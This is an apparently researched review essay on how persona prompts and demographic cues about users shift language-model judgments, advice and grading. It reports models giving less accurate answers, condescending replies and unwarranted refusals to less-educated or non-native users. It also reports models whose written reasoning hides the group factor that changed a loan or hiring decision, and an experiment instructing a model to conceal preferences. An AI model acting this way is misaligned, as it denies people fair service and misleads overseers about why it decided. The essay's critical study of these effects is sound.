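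Models with a persona were up to 9% worse at telling true headlines from false ones than the same models without one. This is weaker evidence of motivated reasoning than the gun-control result, because even an irrelevant detail such as a favourite colour can lower a model's accuracy. The gun-control test avoids this problem by comparing how the same political persona scores on two kinds of evidence, since a general loss of ability would lower both scores.

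But a model could show this gap without reasoning about the numbers. If it ignored the table and always gave the opinion expected of a Democrat, it would be right whenever the data favoured gun control and wrong otherwise. Kahan and colleagues could reject this explanation for their human participants, because those with weak numerical skills did worse than those with strong skills even when the correct answer suited their politics. Researchers could run a similar check on a model by making the arithmetic harder. If its accuracy stayed the same on tables where the correct answer suited the persona's politics, the model probably wasn't using the numbers.

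Dash and colleagues also tried prompts intended to reduce the bias, but these were largely ineffective. General warnings against stereotyping also didn't work reliably with ChatGPT-3.5. One possible reason is that the model is told to answer impartially while still being told to answer as a partisan.

Models without a persona don't seem to reason like human partisans. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) repeated four earlier human experiments on ten models. In one, telling participants that they would have to justify their party affiliation moved their views on an energy law towards their party's position. The researchers checked whether each experiment's conditions fell in the same order for models and people, using a correlation that is 1 when the orders match exactly and near 0 when they are unrelated. The highest correlation was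 0.53, for GPT-4o mini on the energy law, but the same model scored −0.26 on another experiment. Several models failed to answer so often that the researchers had to leave them out of some comparisons.

These results suggest that the persona instruction plays a large part in the partisan pattern. A reminder about party loyalty has little relevance to a model that hasn't been assigned a party. But adding an identity may not be enough to produce the pattern. Pate and colleagues also gave demographic prompts to some of the models in an experiment about fracking and carbon nanotubes, and the results still supported their main conclusion.

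### Labels and the reasons given for them

Identity can also affect judgments that involve no arithmetic, such as whether a post counts as hate speech. In *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning*, three models classified 500 social media posts as normal, offensive or hate speech and listed the words that led to each decision. The researchers compared the labels and the words with those chosen by human annotators.

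Of the 21 personas, 11 significantly improved Mistral-Medium's labels and 16 significantly worsened Qwen3-32B's. No persona significantly improved any model's choice of words. The researchers suggest that safety training gives models a way of explaining such decisions that a persona can't easily change.

Whether personas changed the labels more than the reasons varied by model and type of persona. The study also measured how far the personas agreed with one another, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Mistral-Medium's political personas agreed less about labels (0.57) than about the words they gave as reasons (0.75), and Qwen3-32B's personas of every kind tended to do the same. For GPT-OSS-120B and Mistral-Medium's other personas, the words varied more. Small differences between the label and word scores mean little, because a list of words offers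 many more ways to disagree than a choice of three labels.

Personas may have improved the labels without improving the models' understanding of the posts. All three models rated posts as more severe than the annotators did, so a persona that only makes a model more lenient will correct some of the excess. The most accurate personas tended to be the ones that flagged less, such as the male, white, atheist and right-wing personas. If the personas had contributed a group's knowledge of what offends it, the best persona should have depended on whom the post attacked, but much the same personas did best throughout. For example, Mistral-Medium was most accurate as an atheist on posts about race or ethnicity, and as a white person on posts about religion.

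One post joked that white South Africans manage to look corporate in swimming costumes. GPT-OSS-120B labelled it hate speech when assigned the persona of a person with higher education, offensive as a left-wing person and normal as a right-wing person. As a person with no formal education, the model chose "offensive" in ordinary analytical prose and only then switched to the character's voice, with "I ain't never been to school much". In this example, the persona's way of speaking seems to have been added after the decision without influencing it.

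The study also compared personas with real groups on two other tasks, answering commonsense questions and judging the sentiment of film reviews. People from six groups, defined by age and ethnicity, had labelled the same items. If a persona imitates its group, a model playing a young Hispanic person should agree with young Hispanic annotators more than the same model does with no persona. Matching the persona to the group did not significantly improve agreement. With a young Black female persona, Qwen3-32B's score on the film reviews fell by 9.2%. The personas gave nearly identical labels, with agreement scores between 0.84 and 0.98, so they did not usually exaggerate group differences.

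### The same argument from different speakers

A persona can also change how much weight other agents give to an argument. Li and colleagues paired a model that had an assigned persona with a copy that had none, and started them on opposing positions. They wrote the opening answers in advance with the help of models and used the same ones for every persona, so no persona could begin with a better argument. They measured trust as the share of cases in which the copy without a persona switched to the other's position, and persistence as the share in which the model with the persona kept its own.

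One task used 455 graduate-level science questions. The table shows the gap between the highest and lowest persona on each measure, in percentage points. The accuracy figures come from a separate test in which each model answered alone.

| Model and personas | Accuracy alone | Trust | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, gender | 2.2 | 10.8 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, race | 4.2 | 8.5 | 6.4 |
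| GPT-4o, gender | 5.0 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| GPT-4o, race | 3.3 | 5.0 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3, gender | 4.4 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3, race | 5.7 | 2.4 | 2.3 |

Li and colleagues conclude that accuracy is fairly stable across personas and that the bias comes mainly from the interaction. This describes Gemini 1.5 Pro well, but accuracy varied more than trust across GPT-4o's gender personas and both sets of DeepSeek-V3 personas. For DeepSeek-V3, having a gender persona mattered more than which one it was. Its accuracy with a gender persona differed from its accuracy without one by an average of 18 points.

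The trust gaps were often larger in a second task, where one agent tried to change another's mind about 854 political, ethical and social claims. White personas were the least trusted racial group in all three models. GPT-4o was persuaded by a white persona 66.4% of the time and by an Asian persona 78.7% of the time, although their arguments were identical. Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 trusted Black personas most, the opposite of what a stereotype of Black people as less competent would predict.

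Li and colleagues connect the low trust in white and male personas to surveys showing declining public trust in elites. The connection is weak because most white people and most men don't belong to an elite, and because no human participants judged these arguments. Post-training that discourages models from dismissing minority speakers could produce the same result.

When both agents had personas, they gave way more often to an agent from their own group in 11 of the 12 combinations of model, task and type of persona. On the social claims, Gemini 1.5 Pro's racial personas gave way 46.0% of the time to a member of the same group, compared with 33.7% across all pairs. This comes close to motivated reasoning, because arguments were more persuasive when they came from the agent's own group.

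Yeste, Greco and colleagues (2026), in *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?*, found a similar effect with politicians and could compare it with opinion polls. They took 1,075 posts by the leaders of Spain's three main parties, removed the names of the leaders and parties, and had personas played by GPT-OSS-20B judge each post four times, once with no author named and once each attributed to the Socialist Pedro Sánchez, the conservative Alberto Núñez Feijóo and the radical-right Santiago Abascal. The persona descriptions contained moral or cultural values but no party or ideology. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked each persona to place itself on a left-right scale.

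On a scale from −1 (reject) to +1 (support), attributing a post to Sánchez or Feijóo lowered average support by 0.10, and attributing it to Abascal lowered it by 0.19. Left-wing personas penalised Sánchez least, and right-wing personas penalised Feijóo least. Each persona judged the same text under every name, so differences in the posts can't explain these results. A bias in the model itself may explain part of the extra penalty for Abascal. Yeste and colleagues cite an earlier study of 14 models that found markedly negative sentiment towards him.

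Left, centre and right personas preferred the leaders in the same order as survey respondents did on average across 48 monthly surveys taken between 2022 and 2026. The match held in every survey up to June 2024, when the model's knowledge ends, but weakened among right-wing respondents from 2025. This timing suggests that the personas reflect Spanish politics as described in the model's training text. The surveys can't confirm the size of the effects, though, because respondents rated the leaders rather than judging the posts.

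### Imitation or caricature

Assigning a persona may change a model's answers because the model has learned how real groups differ, or because it exaggerates or invents the difference. A faithful imitation would reproduce both the size of the gap between groups and the disagreement within each group. An exaggerated one may still get the direction of the gap right, so matching the order of preferences, as in the Spanish study, doesn't rule out exaggeration.

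A model can caricature a group even when its beliefs about the group are accurate. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another support a policy, and a model has learned both figures correctly. If it always gives the most likely answer, every persona from the first group will support the policy and every persona from the second will oppose it, which turns a real gap of 20 points into a gap of 100. This is a particular risk in studies that set the temperature to zero, as Li et al. and Yeste et al. did.

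In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) found a similar loss of variety in the probabilities that models assign to answers. They asked five open models 100 questions from American opinion surveys and compared the probability of each answer with the share of the matching group that had chosen it. Llama-3.3-70B was good at finding a group's majority opinion, so a researcher who checked only that would have thought the imitation was good. But in 88% of cases it gave a single answer a probability above 0.999, and overall its answers were further from the real distributions than random answers were.

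The amount of stereotyping also depended on how the prompt introduced the persona. Lutz and colleagues tested nine prompt formats on 15 combinations of gender and race or ethnicity. The prompts assigned the role directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), described someone in the third person, or presented the identity through interview answers. They signalled the group with an explicit term, a category label, or a surname with a title. The models then described themselves in character.

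To measure stereotyping, the researchers counted the words that appeared unusually often for a group compared with white or male personas. For Black personas these included "resilience" and "strength", and for Asian women "petite". In all five models, interview formats produced fewer such words than direct roles, and names produced fewer than explicit terms. Interview formats and names also reduced the differences between groups. Format had its most extreme effect on language. When an English prompt told OLMo-2-32B to think of somebody explicitly described as Hispanic, 98.8% of the self-descriptions weren't in English. In the interview format with explicit terms, all of them were in English.

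Names may reduce stereotyping because they are weaker signals of group membership. For example, some models placed people in France when their surnames were common among Black Americans. The interview result is more informative because the prompt still states the group. If a model had one fixed representation of Hispanic people, rewording the introduction shouldn't change its output so much. The interview format also brought opinions modestly closer to the real survey answers in OLMo-2-7B, the best-performing model.

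Some persona effects have not been compared with human responses. In *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models*, four models rated the emotions a persona would feel on reading a headline. In 82 of 84 significant differences between Black and white personas, the models gave the Black persona more negative emotions. The pattern also appeared on headlines unrelated to race, and telling the models whether a headline was true or false didn't remove it. Real Black and white readers might differ in the same way, but finding out would require their ratings of the same headlines.

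The most useful human data would come from members of the relevant groups given the same items and instructions as the personas. Researchers could then compare people and personas on the gap between groups and the spread within each group. They could also check whether a persona's answers predict those of its own group better than those of other groups, as in the study of commonsense questions and film reviews. Even a close match would not settle whether simulating a group is fair to its members.

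Much of the human data needed to test personas for motivated reasoning already exists. The 9.3-point gap that Stagnaro and colleagues found is a rough benchmark for political personas. Because the human estimates vary so much, a strict test would compare results topic by topic and recruit new participants. The COVID-19 tables offer a sharper test because the human participants showed no partisan gap on them. If Democratic and Republican personas split over masks and vaccines as they do over guns, the model would be adding a division that the human participants didn't have.

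## Tests with cues about the user or the person being judged

People who ask a chatbot for advice seldom tell it to play a character, but they often reveal who they are through cues such as a name stored in their account, their earlier messages or their way of writing. Tests that use such cues are therefore closer to ordinary use than tests with assigned personas. A bad answer is also harder to excuse in these tests, because the model was not told to imitate anyone.

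*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) ranks cues by external validity, meaning how well a finding holds outside the study. Conversations written by real people rank highest, because every message after the first has a conversation history. Statements such as "I am a woman" before an unrelated question are rarer in practice but give the experimenter more control.

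### Real conversations

In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) added a question to the end of each of 8,011 conversations between 1,396 people and chatbots. The questions covered symptoms, legal rights, government benefits, politically charged facts and starting salaries. The participants had reported their gender, ethnicity, age and other details separately, so the researchers could compare the answers different groups would get from Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B.

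The researchers designed the questions so that the user's group shouldn't matter. A doctor checked that it shouldn't matter for the symptoms in the medical questions, and the salary questions stated the job, location, education and experience. Even so, on some topics the models gave significantly different answers to Black and White users, or to women and men, on more than half the questions. This figure overstates how much ordinary advice varies between groups, because the researchers kept the medical and legal questions on which each model was least certain, and with thousands of conversations even a tiny difference can be statistically significant.

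The shifts didn't consistently favour or harm disadvantaged groups. Both models were more likely to tell men that they qualified for benefits than to tell women or non-binary users. Both suggested lower salaries to non-White users, but Llama 3 suggested higher salaries to women than to men. Both also tended to advise non-White users to see a doctor more often, which could mean better care or needless worry. In legal advice, Qwen3 gave Black users more favourable answers than White users, and the two models tended to have opposite biases.

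The largest salary gap was just over $400. Most of the Black participants were from Africa, so the race results are weak evidence of how the models would treat Black Americans.

A follow-up, *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026), gives a better idea of the size of these effects. It used three other models and added a second collection of 26,521 conversations. Where recommended salaries differed significantly between groups, the gap between the highest and lowest group averaged $360 and never exceeded $571. The largest gap on the yes-or-no questions was about five percentage points. But salary recommendations could differ by as much as $20,000 between two individual conversations.

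Most of that variation came from the topics users had discussed. Conversations about luxury travel raised the recommended salary, and conversations about budgets or job hunting lowered it. With Gemma 3 12B, the salaries recommended to two users from the same group differed by $1,678 on average when they had discussed different topics and by $1,494 when they had discussed the same one. For two users from different groups, the average differences were $1,681 and $1,508. A different topic therefore added more than $170 to the difference, while a different group added $3 or $14.

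The models also seem to have had trouble telling who the users were. When the researchers asked a stronger model, Kimi K2.6, to guess, only its guesses about gender and English proficiency were better than always naming the most common group. Classifiers trained on the internal activity of two of the advice-giving models also performed poorly. This counts against the idea that a model first identifies the user's group and then applies a stereotype.

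Conversation topic can still put a group at a disadvantage. Younger users talked about job hunting more often, and those conversations led to lower salaries even if the model didn't infer the user's age. But topic explains only part of the gaps. When Neplenbroek and colleagues added topic to their statistical model, the influence of the demographic variables typically fell by about 14%.

### Six kinds of cue

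If a model responded to the group itself, it shouldn't matter much how the prompt revealed that group. Weeber and colleagues tested this with six cues. They gave the user's name or stated the user's group, each in either the system prompt or the user prompt, or they added an earlier conversation written by a real person or by a language model simulating one.

The cues represented ten kinds of user, which the paper calls personas, though the models weren't asked to adopt them. Each persona was defined by one attribute: gender (male, female or non-binary), race or ethnicity (Black, Asian, Hispanic or White), or age (one of three ranges). The researchers put 1,666 questions to seven models, two each from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families plus GPT-4o mini. The questions consisted of 500 from Kearney and colleagues' set, 500 medical claims to label true or false, 500 personal disputes from an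 internet forum and 166 requests for writing on political issues. The researchers used several versions of each cue and collected three responses to each prompt, for a total of 10,530,786 responses.

The correlations between the cues ranged from 0.91 to 0.96, but they mostly reflect differences between questions, so they don't show that the cues are interchangeable. A model will suggest a higher salary for a software engineer than for a cashier whichever cue it sees, and adding $5,000 for one group would barely change that order. On the salary questions, the correlations were all above 0.98, yet models suggested up to $5,000 more for older users than for younger ones when the prompt stated their age.

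A better test is whether each cue produces the same differences between groups. Each cue had 24 comparisons, one for each combination of eight tasks and three attributes. Stating the group in the user prompt produced significant differences in 20 of them. Names in the system prompt did so in only one, which could easily be chance across 24 tests. Conversations written by real people produced differences in nine, and any other cue gave exactly the same pattern in only two of those nine.

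Weeber and colleagues suggest that a model treats an explicit statement of group membership as a request to take the group into account. This is a reasonable way to interpret a message in which somebody gives their age just before asking for advice. Tests with explicit labels may therefore overestimate how much group membership changes answers in ordinary conversations.

The direction of the age effect can depend on the cue. When the prompt stated that users were older, the models recommended higher salaries and were over ten percentage points more likely to send them to a doctor. Kearney and colleagues found the reverse with real conversations, where models offered older users lower salaries and told them to seek care less often. Age can matter to medical advice, although a doctor had approved these symptoms as ones where it shouldn't. Age is harder to defend as a reason for changing a salary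 when the question already states the applicant's experience.

Results for disadvantaged groups were again mixed. The models were sometimes more than five points less accurate for non-binary users than for men on the forum disputes and medical claims, but they also told non-binary users more often that they could get benefits. The difference between Black and White users on the disputes and the political writing changed direction depending on whether the cue was a conversation or an explicit label.

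The researchers used only five real conversations for each kind of user and didn't control what they were about. Since topic has such a strong effect, some of the nine differences may be due to those particular conversations rather than the groups. This doesn't undermine the main result, that a single cue can't stand in for the others.

### Dialect and inferred race

Dialect is harder to study than a name because it changes the wording of the question. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested dialect alongside names, conversation histories and explicit labels in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*. They used GPT-5 nano to translate questions into African American Vernacular English, and a native speaker reviewed the translations. For example, "I have had unexplained weight loss" became "I done had unexplained weight loss". The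 study covered health, salary and legal advice in 14.8 million prompts to GPT-5.2, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B.

The type of cue affected the answers more than the race it signalled. For each question, the researchers measured how far each cue moved the answer from the one given with no cue. The shifts for Black and White users had a correlation of about 0.98 when the cue was the same, while the shifts for the same group under different cues had a correlation of only about 0.66. Dialect had the lowest correlation with the other cues, at about 0.49.

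Audits that use only one cue are therefore unreliable. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues led to clearly opposite results about which race did better. The same was true of gender. If we treat the most common direction across cues as correct, an audit with a single cue would get it wrong 32% of the time for race and 23% for gender.

One reason for the disagreement is that models often don't recognise what a cue is meant to signal. The researchers asked each model to identify the user's race from the same prompts. This table shows how often it answered "Black" when the cue was meant to signal a Black user:

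| Cue | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit label | 99.3% | 99.4% |
| Name, depending on the list used | 8.6–35.6% | 4.7–11.2% |
| Dialect | 9.7% | 14.5% |
| Conversation history | under 2% | under 2% |

OLMo 2 never identified a user as Black from dialect, yet it had the largest dialect effects of the three models. Depending on the task, its outcomes for the dialect version ranged from 8% lower to 8% higher than for the standard version. It apparently responded to the language without classifying the speaker. Reading level also predicted the answers in all nine combinations of model and task, which fits this explanation.

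The user's race was irrelevant to these questions by design, and the effects ran in both directions. Llama's legal advice tended to be less favourable to Black users. But when GPT-5.2 classified a user as Black, it recommended a salary $1,239 higher than when it classified the user as White, after allowing for the question, the intended race and the reading level. The dialect test also can't separate a speaker's race from the use of a non-standard form, because it compares African American English with standard English, which isn't specifically White. Worse advice harms the user in either case, but the distinction matters a great deal for the question of cause, because a model can disadvantage a group without applying any belief about it.

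### Users with less schooling or weaker English

Most of the advice questions have no answer key, so they can show whether a model is consistent but not whether it is right. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) measured accuracy on 817 questions about common misconceptions and 1,000 school science questions, with a short biography of the user placed before each question. In one biography, Alexei says he comes from a small Russian village, had little schooling and likes fishing and repairing old cars. Another describes a Harvard-trained neuroscientist.

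On the misconception questions, GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B were significantly less accurate when the user's biography described little schooling or a non-native speaker than when there was no biography. On the science questions, GPT-4 was barely affected. A user's education doesn't change which answer is correct, so the shift here clearly hurt the disadvantaged users.

Claude also refused to answer 10.9% of questions from foreigners with little schooling, compared with 3.6% of questions with no biography. Neither attribute alone had much effect, since it refused 3.0% of questions for Americans with little schooling and 3.8% for highly educated foreigners. When it refused a question about the day on which ovulation usually occurs, Claude replied that this was unrelated to fishing, cars and life in a Russian village. It answered the same question correctly for other users. The researchers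 also found condescending or mocking language in 44% of the responses they examined for less educated users, compared with under 1% for highly educated ones.

Some of these replies look more like confusion about who was speaking than contempt for the user. Claude sometimes answered in broken English, or wrote about "my village" as if it were Alexei. The prompt gave the biography and then the question, and the model seems at times to have treated the biography as a role to play. In other replies, it told the user that a question was outside their life experience, which is a judgment about what the user could understand. The replies alone don't show how the model represented the user's competence.

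The original biographies differ in far more than education. The researchers therefore wrote another set in which the language, hobbies and other details matched within each country. These are the percentages of science questions answered correctly:

| Biography | GPT-4 | Claude Opus | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 95.6 | 88.7 |
| American, highly educated | 95.4 | 94.1 | 67.4 |
| American, little schooling | 96.2 | 91.7 | 74.3 |
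| Iranian, highly educated | 96.0 | 94.8 | 77.0 |
| Iranian, little schooling | 95.4 | 69.3 | 66.0 |

Claude's result is strong evidence that the effect of education depends on nationality. Schooling made a difference of 2.4 points for the American and 25.5 for the Iranian. Llama's result needs another explanation, because every biography lowered its score, and the score was lower for the educated American than for the one with little schooling. As with favourite colours in assigned personas, extra text about a person seems to have been enough to disrupt the smaller model.

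Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that the generated biographies are caricatures, which may exaggerate the results. They suggest that bias in training data or in human feedback could be responsible, but their experiment doesn't test either explanation. The study is good evidence that a widely used system once treated such users badly, but because the models tested are old, it is much weaker evidence about current systems.

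### Salary and investment advice

Two studies from October 2026 found larger gaps in financial advice than the tests with chat histories had. For *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) ran 86,000 queries about job negotiations. The first 6,000 stated the candidate's gender and used open-ended questions modelled on those of professionals using a coaching tool. Salary recommendations for men were $2,408 higher on average.

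The other 80,000 queries used typically White first names and matching pronouns, and kept qualifications constant. All four models tested (Llama 3.3 70B, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash) recommended higher targets for men. The gap was $1,594 for Llama and $15,915 for Claude. The researchers call these cues implicit, but a pronoun such as "she" indicates a person's gender almost as plainly as a label does. This may partly explain why the gaps are so much larger than those from conversation histories. Some of the difference may also come from the choice of models, since none of the studies of chat histories or multiple cues tested a Claude model.

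The models also ranked 25 things the candidate could negotiate for. The odds of a higher priority for remote work were 2.3 times as high for women as for men, and the ratio for parental leave was nearly as high. The models tended to rank stock options and help with relocation higher for men. The prompts didn't mention children or a preference for working at home.

This study is a better test than most of whether models' priorities fit stereotypes, because Born and colleagues registered their predictions in advance and had 500 American adults rate how strongly each item was associated with a caregiver or a breadwinner. The ratings were closely related to the models' priorities, with a correlation of −0.71 between how typical of a caregiver an item was and how much more the models emphasised it for men.

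The salary gap clearly disadvantages women, since the candidates were otherwise the same. The difference in priorities is harder to judge, because parental leave is valuable and some women and men would welcome the suggestion. But the model bases it on a guess about the user's family, and a user who sees only one list can't tell what was left out. The result also can't show whether the model learned the association from stereotypes about women, accurate descriptions of what women ask for, or both.

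The same problem is more acute in *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (Mahajan, 2026), because the prompts left out how much money the user had and the model had to invent it. GPT-4o produced 31,734 responses for fictional Indians who differed in gender, caste, education, employment and other details. It gave each person financial advice and estimated their wealth, income and savings before and after following it.

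According to Mahajan, men started with 60.1% more than comparable women and were still 46.8% ahead after the advice. Adding the person's district reduced the gap after the advice to 7.9%, which would suggest that the model relies on gender when it has little other information. But the averages in the paper's own table add up to a lead for men of about 48% before the advice, and about 47% after the advice in the prompts that included a district. The paper therefore doesn't reliably show that location removes most of the gap, although men are ahead in every version of the numbers.

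Caste also had a large effect. The official categories include Other Backward Classes, Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, which cover historically disadvantaged groups, and a General category for everyone else. In the same table, projected resources after the advice are about 25% lower for Other Backward Classes than for the General category, and about 38% lower for Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes.

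Real wealth in India varies with gender and caste, so a lower estimate could be accurate as a group average. The people are fictional, so there is no correct figure to compare it with. The stronger objection is that the model used its estimates to give different advice, more often steering women towards cautious saving and basic financial literacy, and men towards investment and starting a business. Wealth can be a legitimate reason to give different advice, but a financial adviser who didn't know how much money a client had could ask instead of guessing.

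### Judging other people

When a model marks an essay, or advises on a hiring or loan decision, the person affected may never see the prompt or the reasons. *Veracity Bias and Beyond* (Zhou and Di Eugenio, 2025) reports two tests on five older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet. In the first, a model saw one correct and one incorrect solution to the same problem and had to say which demographic group the student who wrote each one belonged to. The prompt gave no information about this, so a sensible model would refuse or choose at random.

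For each group, the researchers subtracted its share of the incorrect solutions from its share of the correct ones. In mathematics, Black students had the most unfavourable balance in all five models, by 20 to 38 percentage points. The same was true of three models in coding, while GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B most often attributed wrong answers to White students. GPT-4o refused 14% of the mathematics questions and 28% of the coding questions when the prompt named the groups. No model refused when the prompt used names typical of each group instead.

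Some of the smaller scores mean little because chance alone could produce them. Each score is the largest difference among the groups, so with 100 questions, random choices would typically score about seven points, not zero as Zhou and Di Eugenio say. Chance can't plausibly explain the mathematics results for Black students, which fit a familiar stereotype. The gender results don't fit one, since GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro all tended to attribute the correct mathematics solutions to women. In GPT-4o the difference was 36 points.

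Few teachers would ask a chatbot to guess a student's race, so this test measures an association more than a likely harm. In the second test, which is closer to real use, the models graded the same work several times with only the student's stated identity changed. A fair grader should ignore that identity. Changing the race altered GPT-4o's verdict on 17% of the mathematics solutions, compared with 9% when the researchers swapped meaningless placeholders. Claude 3 Sonnet's verdicts on mathematics didn't change.

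The largest preference was in essay marking, where Hispanic students tended to score higher than Asian students for identical essays. This doesn't match a simple ranking of groups by supposed ability. The evidence is also weak, because the essay percentages are all consistent with a sample of 30, and Gemini changed more of its essay marks when given meaningless placeholders than when given the student's race.

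A model that judges people fairly when their group is stated might not do so when it has to infer the group. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov, 2026) tested this with 100 everyday moral dilemmas, each with two possible decisions, one of them better for the person described. The models decided first without knowing anyone's race or gender, then with the person's group stated, and then when they had to work out the group from a logic puzzle. A clue might be that two people have the same gender. The study tested 14 models but left one out of the main analysis because it usually failed to answer.

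The puzzles have an advantage over names and dialect because each has exactly one solution, so a model's answer can be checked. Nearly all the models identified the right group more than 93% of the time even on the hardest puzzles, so they hadn't simply missed the cue. When the label was hidden, models switched to the decision that was worse for the person 4.4 percentage points more often, and to the better decision only 0.9 points more often. Shafiei and colleagues conclude that models behave fairly when a visible label makes the prompt look like a fairness test.

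The results for each group suggest a more cautious reading. This table gives the average rate of switches in the person's favour minus the rate of switches against them, in percentage points:

| Person described as | Group stated | Group hidden in puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Man | +0.5 | −2.7 |
| Woman | +2.8 | −0.9 |
| Non-binary | +3.1 | −0.5 |
| Asian | +3.9 | +0.3 |
| Black | +1.9 | −1.4 |
| Hispanic | −0.1 | −5.1 |
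| Muslim | +2.2 | −0.9 |
| White | +2.8 | −0.1 |

Scores fell for every group with the puzzle, including men and White people. They fell most for Hispanic people, and by about three to four points for the other groups. The spread between genders hardly changed, and the spread between the racial and religious groups grew from 4.0 to 5.4 points. If the visible label had been suppressing prejudice against disadvantaged groups, hiding it should have lowered their scores much more than the others'.

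Solving a puzzle could also change a model's decisions for reasons unrelated to identity. The researchers tested this with a puzzle that had no demographic content, and found that the extra reasoning explained most of the gap in the smaller open models. In the leading models, whether the label was visible mattered more, but their gaps were also smaller, and GPT-4o moved in the person's favour when the label was hidden. When names replaced the puzzles, most models shifted in the same direction as they had with the puzzles. This is better evidence about ordinary use, because a chatbot doesn't normally learn someone's identity by solving a logic puzzle.

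## Whether written reasoning reveals the influence

Researchers can detect the effect of a demographic cue by comparing a model's answers to many versions of the same case, but a rejected loan applicant, or a bank employee checking the decision, sees only one answer. If the model explains its decision step by step, only that explanation could show either of them that religion or gender had changed the outcome.

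Arcuschin and colleagues searched for influences that such a reader would miss, which they call unverbalized biases. They compare pairs of cases that differ in one factor. Let D⁺ be the number of cases that the model accepts only with the factor, and D⁻ the number that it accepts only without it. The factor is an unverbalized bias if both of these conditions hold:

- D⁺ and D⁻ differ significantly by McNemar's test, so the flips lean in one direction.
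- The model cites the factor as a reason in at most 30% of the flipped cases.

Repeating a detail from the application doesn't count as citing it, but dismissing it does, as when a model calls religion "not a factor". The 30% limit is somewhat arbitrary, but it rarely changes the result, because only 8% of the factors that reached this check had a citation rate between 20% and 40%.

### How the search works

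To find candidate factors, the researchers sort the cases into ten clusters and take three from each. OpenAI's o3 model reads these 30 cases and suggests details that might affect a decision. It doesn't see the answers of the model under test, so it can't choose factors to fit them. But the method misses any influence that o3 doesn't suggest.

GPT-4.1-mini then edits the cases to add or remove each factor, for example by changing "Brad" to "Jamal" or "(He/him)" to "(She/her)". Some edits change more than the intended factor. When the model replaced an elite university with a community college to test the effect of prestige, it often also replaced a bachelor's degree with a lower qualification. GPT-5.2 checks a sample of the pairs for such problems, and the researchers drop a factor if more than a quarter of its pairs fail. This removed 235 of 556 factors.

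Next, the model under test answers the original cases. If it cites a factor in more than 30% of these answers, the researchers drop that factor too, because a reader could see it. They test the remaining factors on about 200 cases and double the sample at each stage. GPT-5-mini checks whether the model cited the factor when its decision flipped, and the researchers use McNemar's test to check whether decisions flip more often in one direction than the other. They stop testing a factor early if the evidence is already very strong, or if the factor has less than a 1% chance of reaching significance. To correct for testing many factors, they divide the usual 5% threshold by the number of factors, so each of 100 factors would need a p-value below 0.0005.

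In a test of the search method, Gemma 3 27B received instructions to favour certain applicants and keep this out of its reasoning. The search found 85% of these hidden preferences. When the instructions were to state the preference openly, the search correctly excluded every case. The weakest step is probably deciding whether a response cites the bias. GPT-5-mini agreed with two human annotators on 84% of 100 responses, and its errors tended to remove real unverbalized biases rather than add false ones.

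### Results for seven models

The researchers tested seven models on 1,336 job applications, 2,500 invented loan applications and 1,500 invented university applications. The table shows the largest unverbalized effect of each kind, in percentage points. Every effect shown favors women or a racial or ethnic minority.

| Model | Hiring: women | Hiring: minority | Loans: women | Loans: minority | Admissions: women | Admissions: minority |
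|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | – | 3.3 | 2.1 | – | – | 5.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.0 | – | – | – | – | 5.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.9 | – | 2.8 | – | 4.3 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 1.7 | – | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | – | 3.1 | 2.1 | – | – | – |
| QwQ-32B | 3.7 | 5.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 6.0 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.1 | 3.7 | – | 6.0 | – | 4.6 |

A dash may mean that the search found no significant effect, or that the model cited the factor too often for the effect to count as unverbalized, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the model treated the groups alike.

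Arcuschin and colleagues describe their effect sizes as lower bounds because their strict procedure suppresses borderline results. That strictness makes the number of biases they found a lower bound, but it doesn't do the same for the effect sizes. When only large estimates can pass a test, the ones that pass tend to be somewhat too large.

The paper's confidence intervals make the evidence look weaker than it is. About a third of them include zero, but the paper calculates them with a formula for two separate groups of applicants, whereas the experiment compared two versions of each applicant. McNemar's test accounts for this pairing and gives much stronger results.

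Some of the other factors could disadvantage minorities indirectly. Both Gemma models and Gemini approved loans 2.1 to 4.8 points more often for applicants described as proficient in English. The Gemma models also favoured formally worded applications. An immigrant who benefits from a minority-sounding name could therefore still be disadvantaged by the way the application is written.

### Two descriptions of the same finances

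Claude Sonnet 4 evaluated two versions of a loan application from a man named Miguel Garcia that differed only in one sentence about his religion. It rejected one version, describing his debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern, and approved the other, writing that his creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Neither explanation cited religion as a reason.

Claude's 3.7-point preference for minority-religion applicants amounts to about 90 extra approvals across the 2,500 applications. Claude cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped.

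Another application came from a janitor with a stated income of $156,564. Claude called the income implausible for a janitor and raised the possibility of fraud when the applicant was Caucasian. It called the same figure "a strong income level" and approved the loan when he was African American. Minority applicants had a 6.0-point advantage in this test, and Claude cited ethnicity in 1.7% of the flipped cases.

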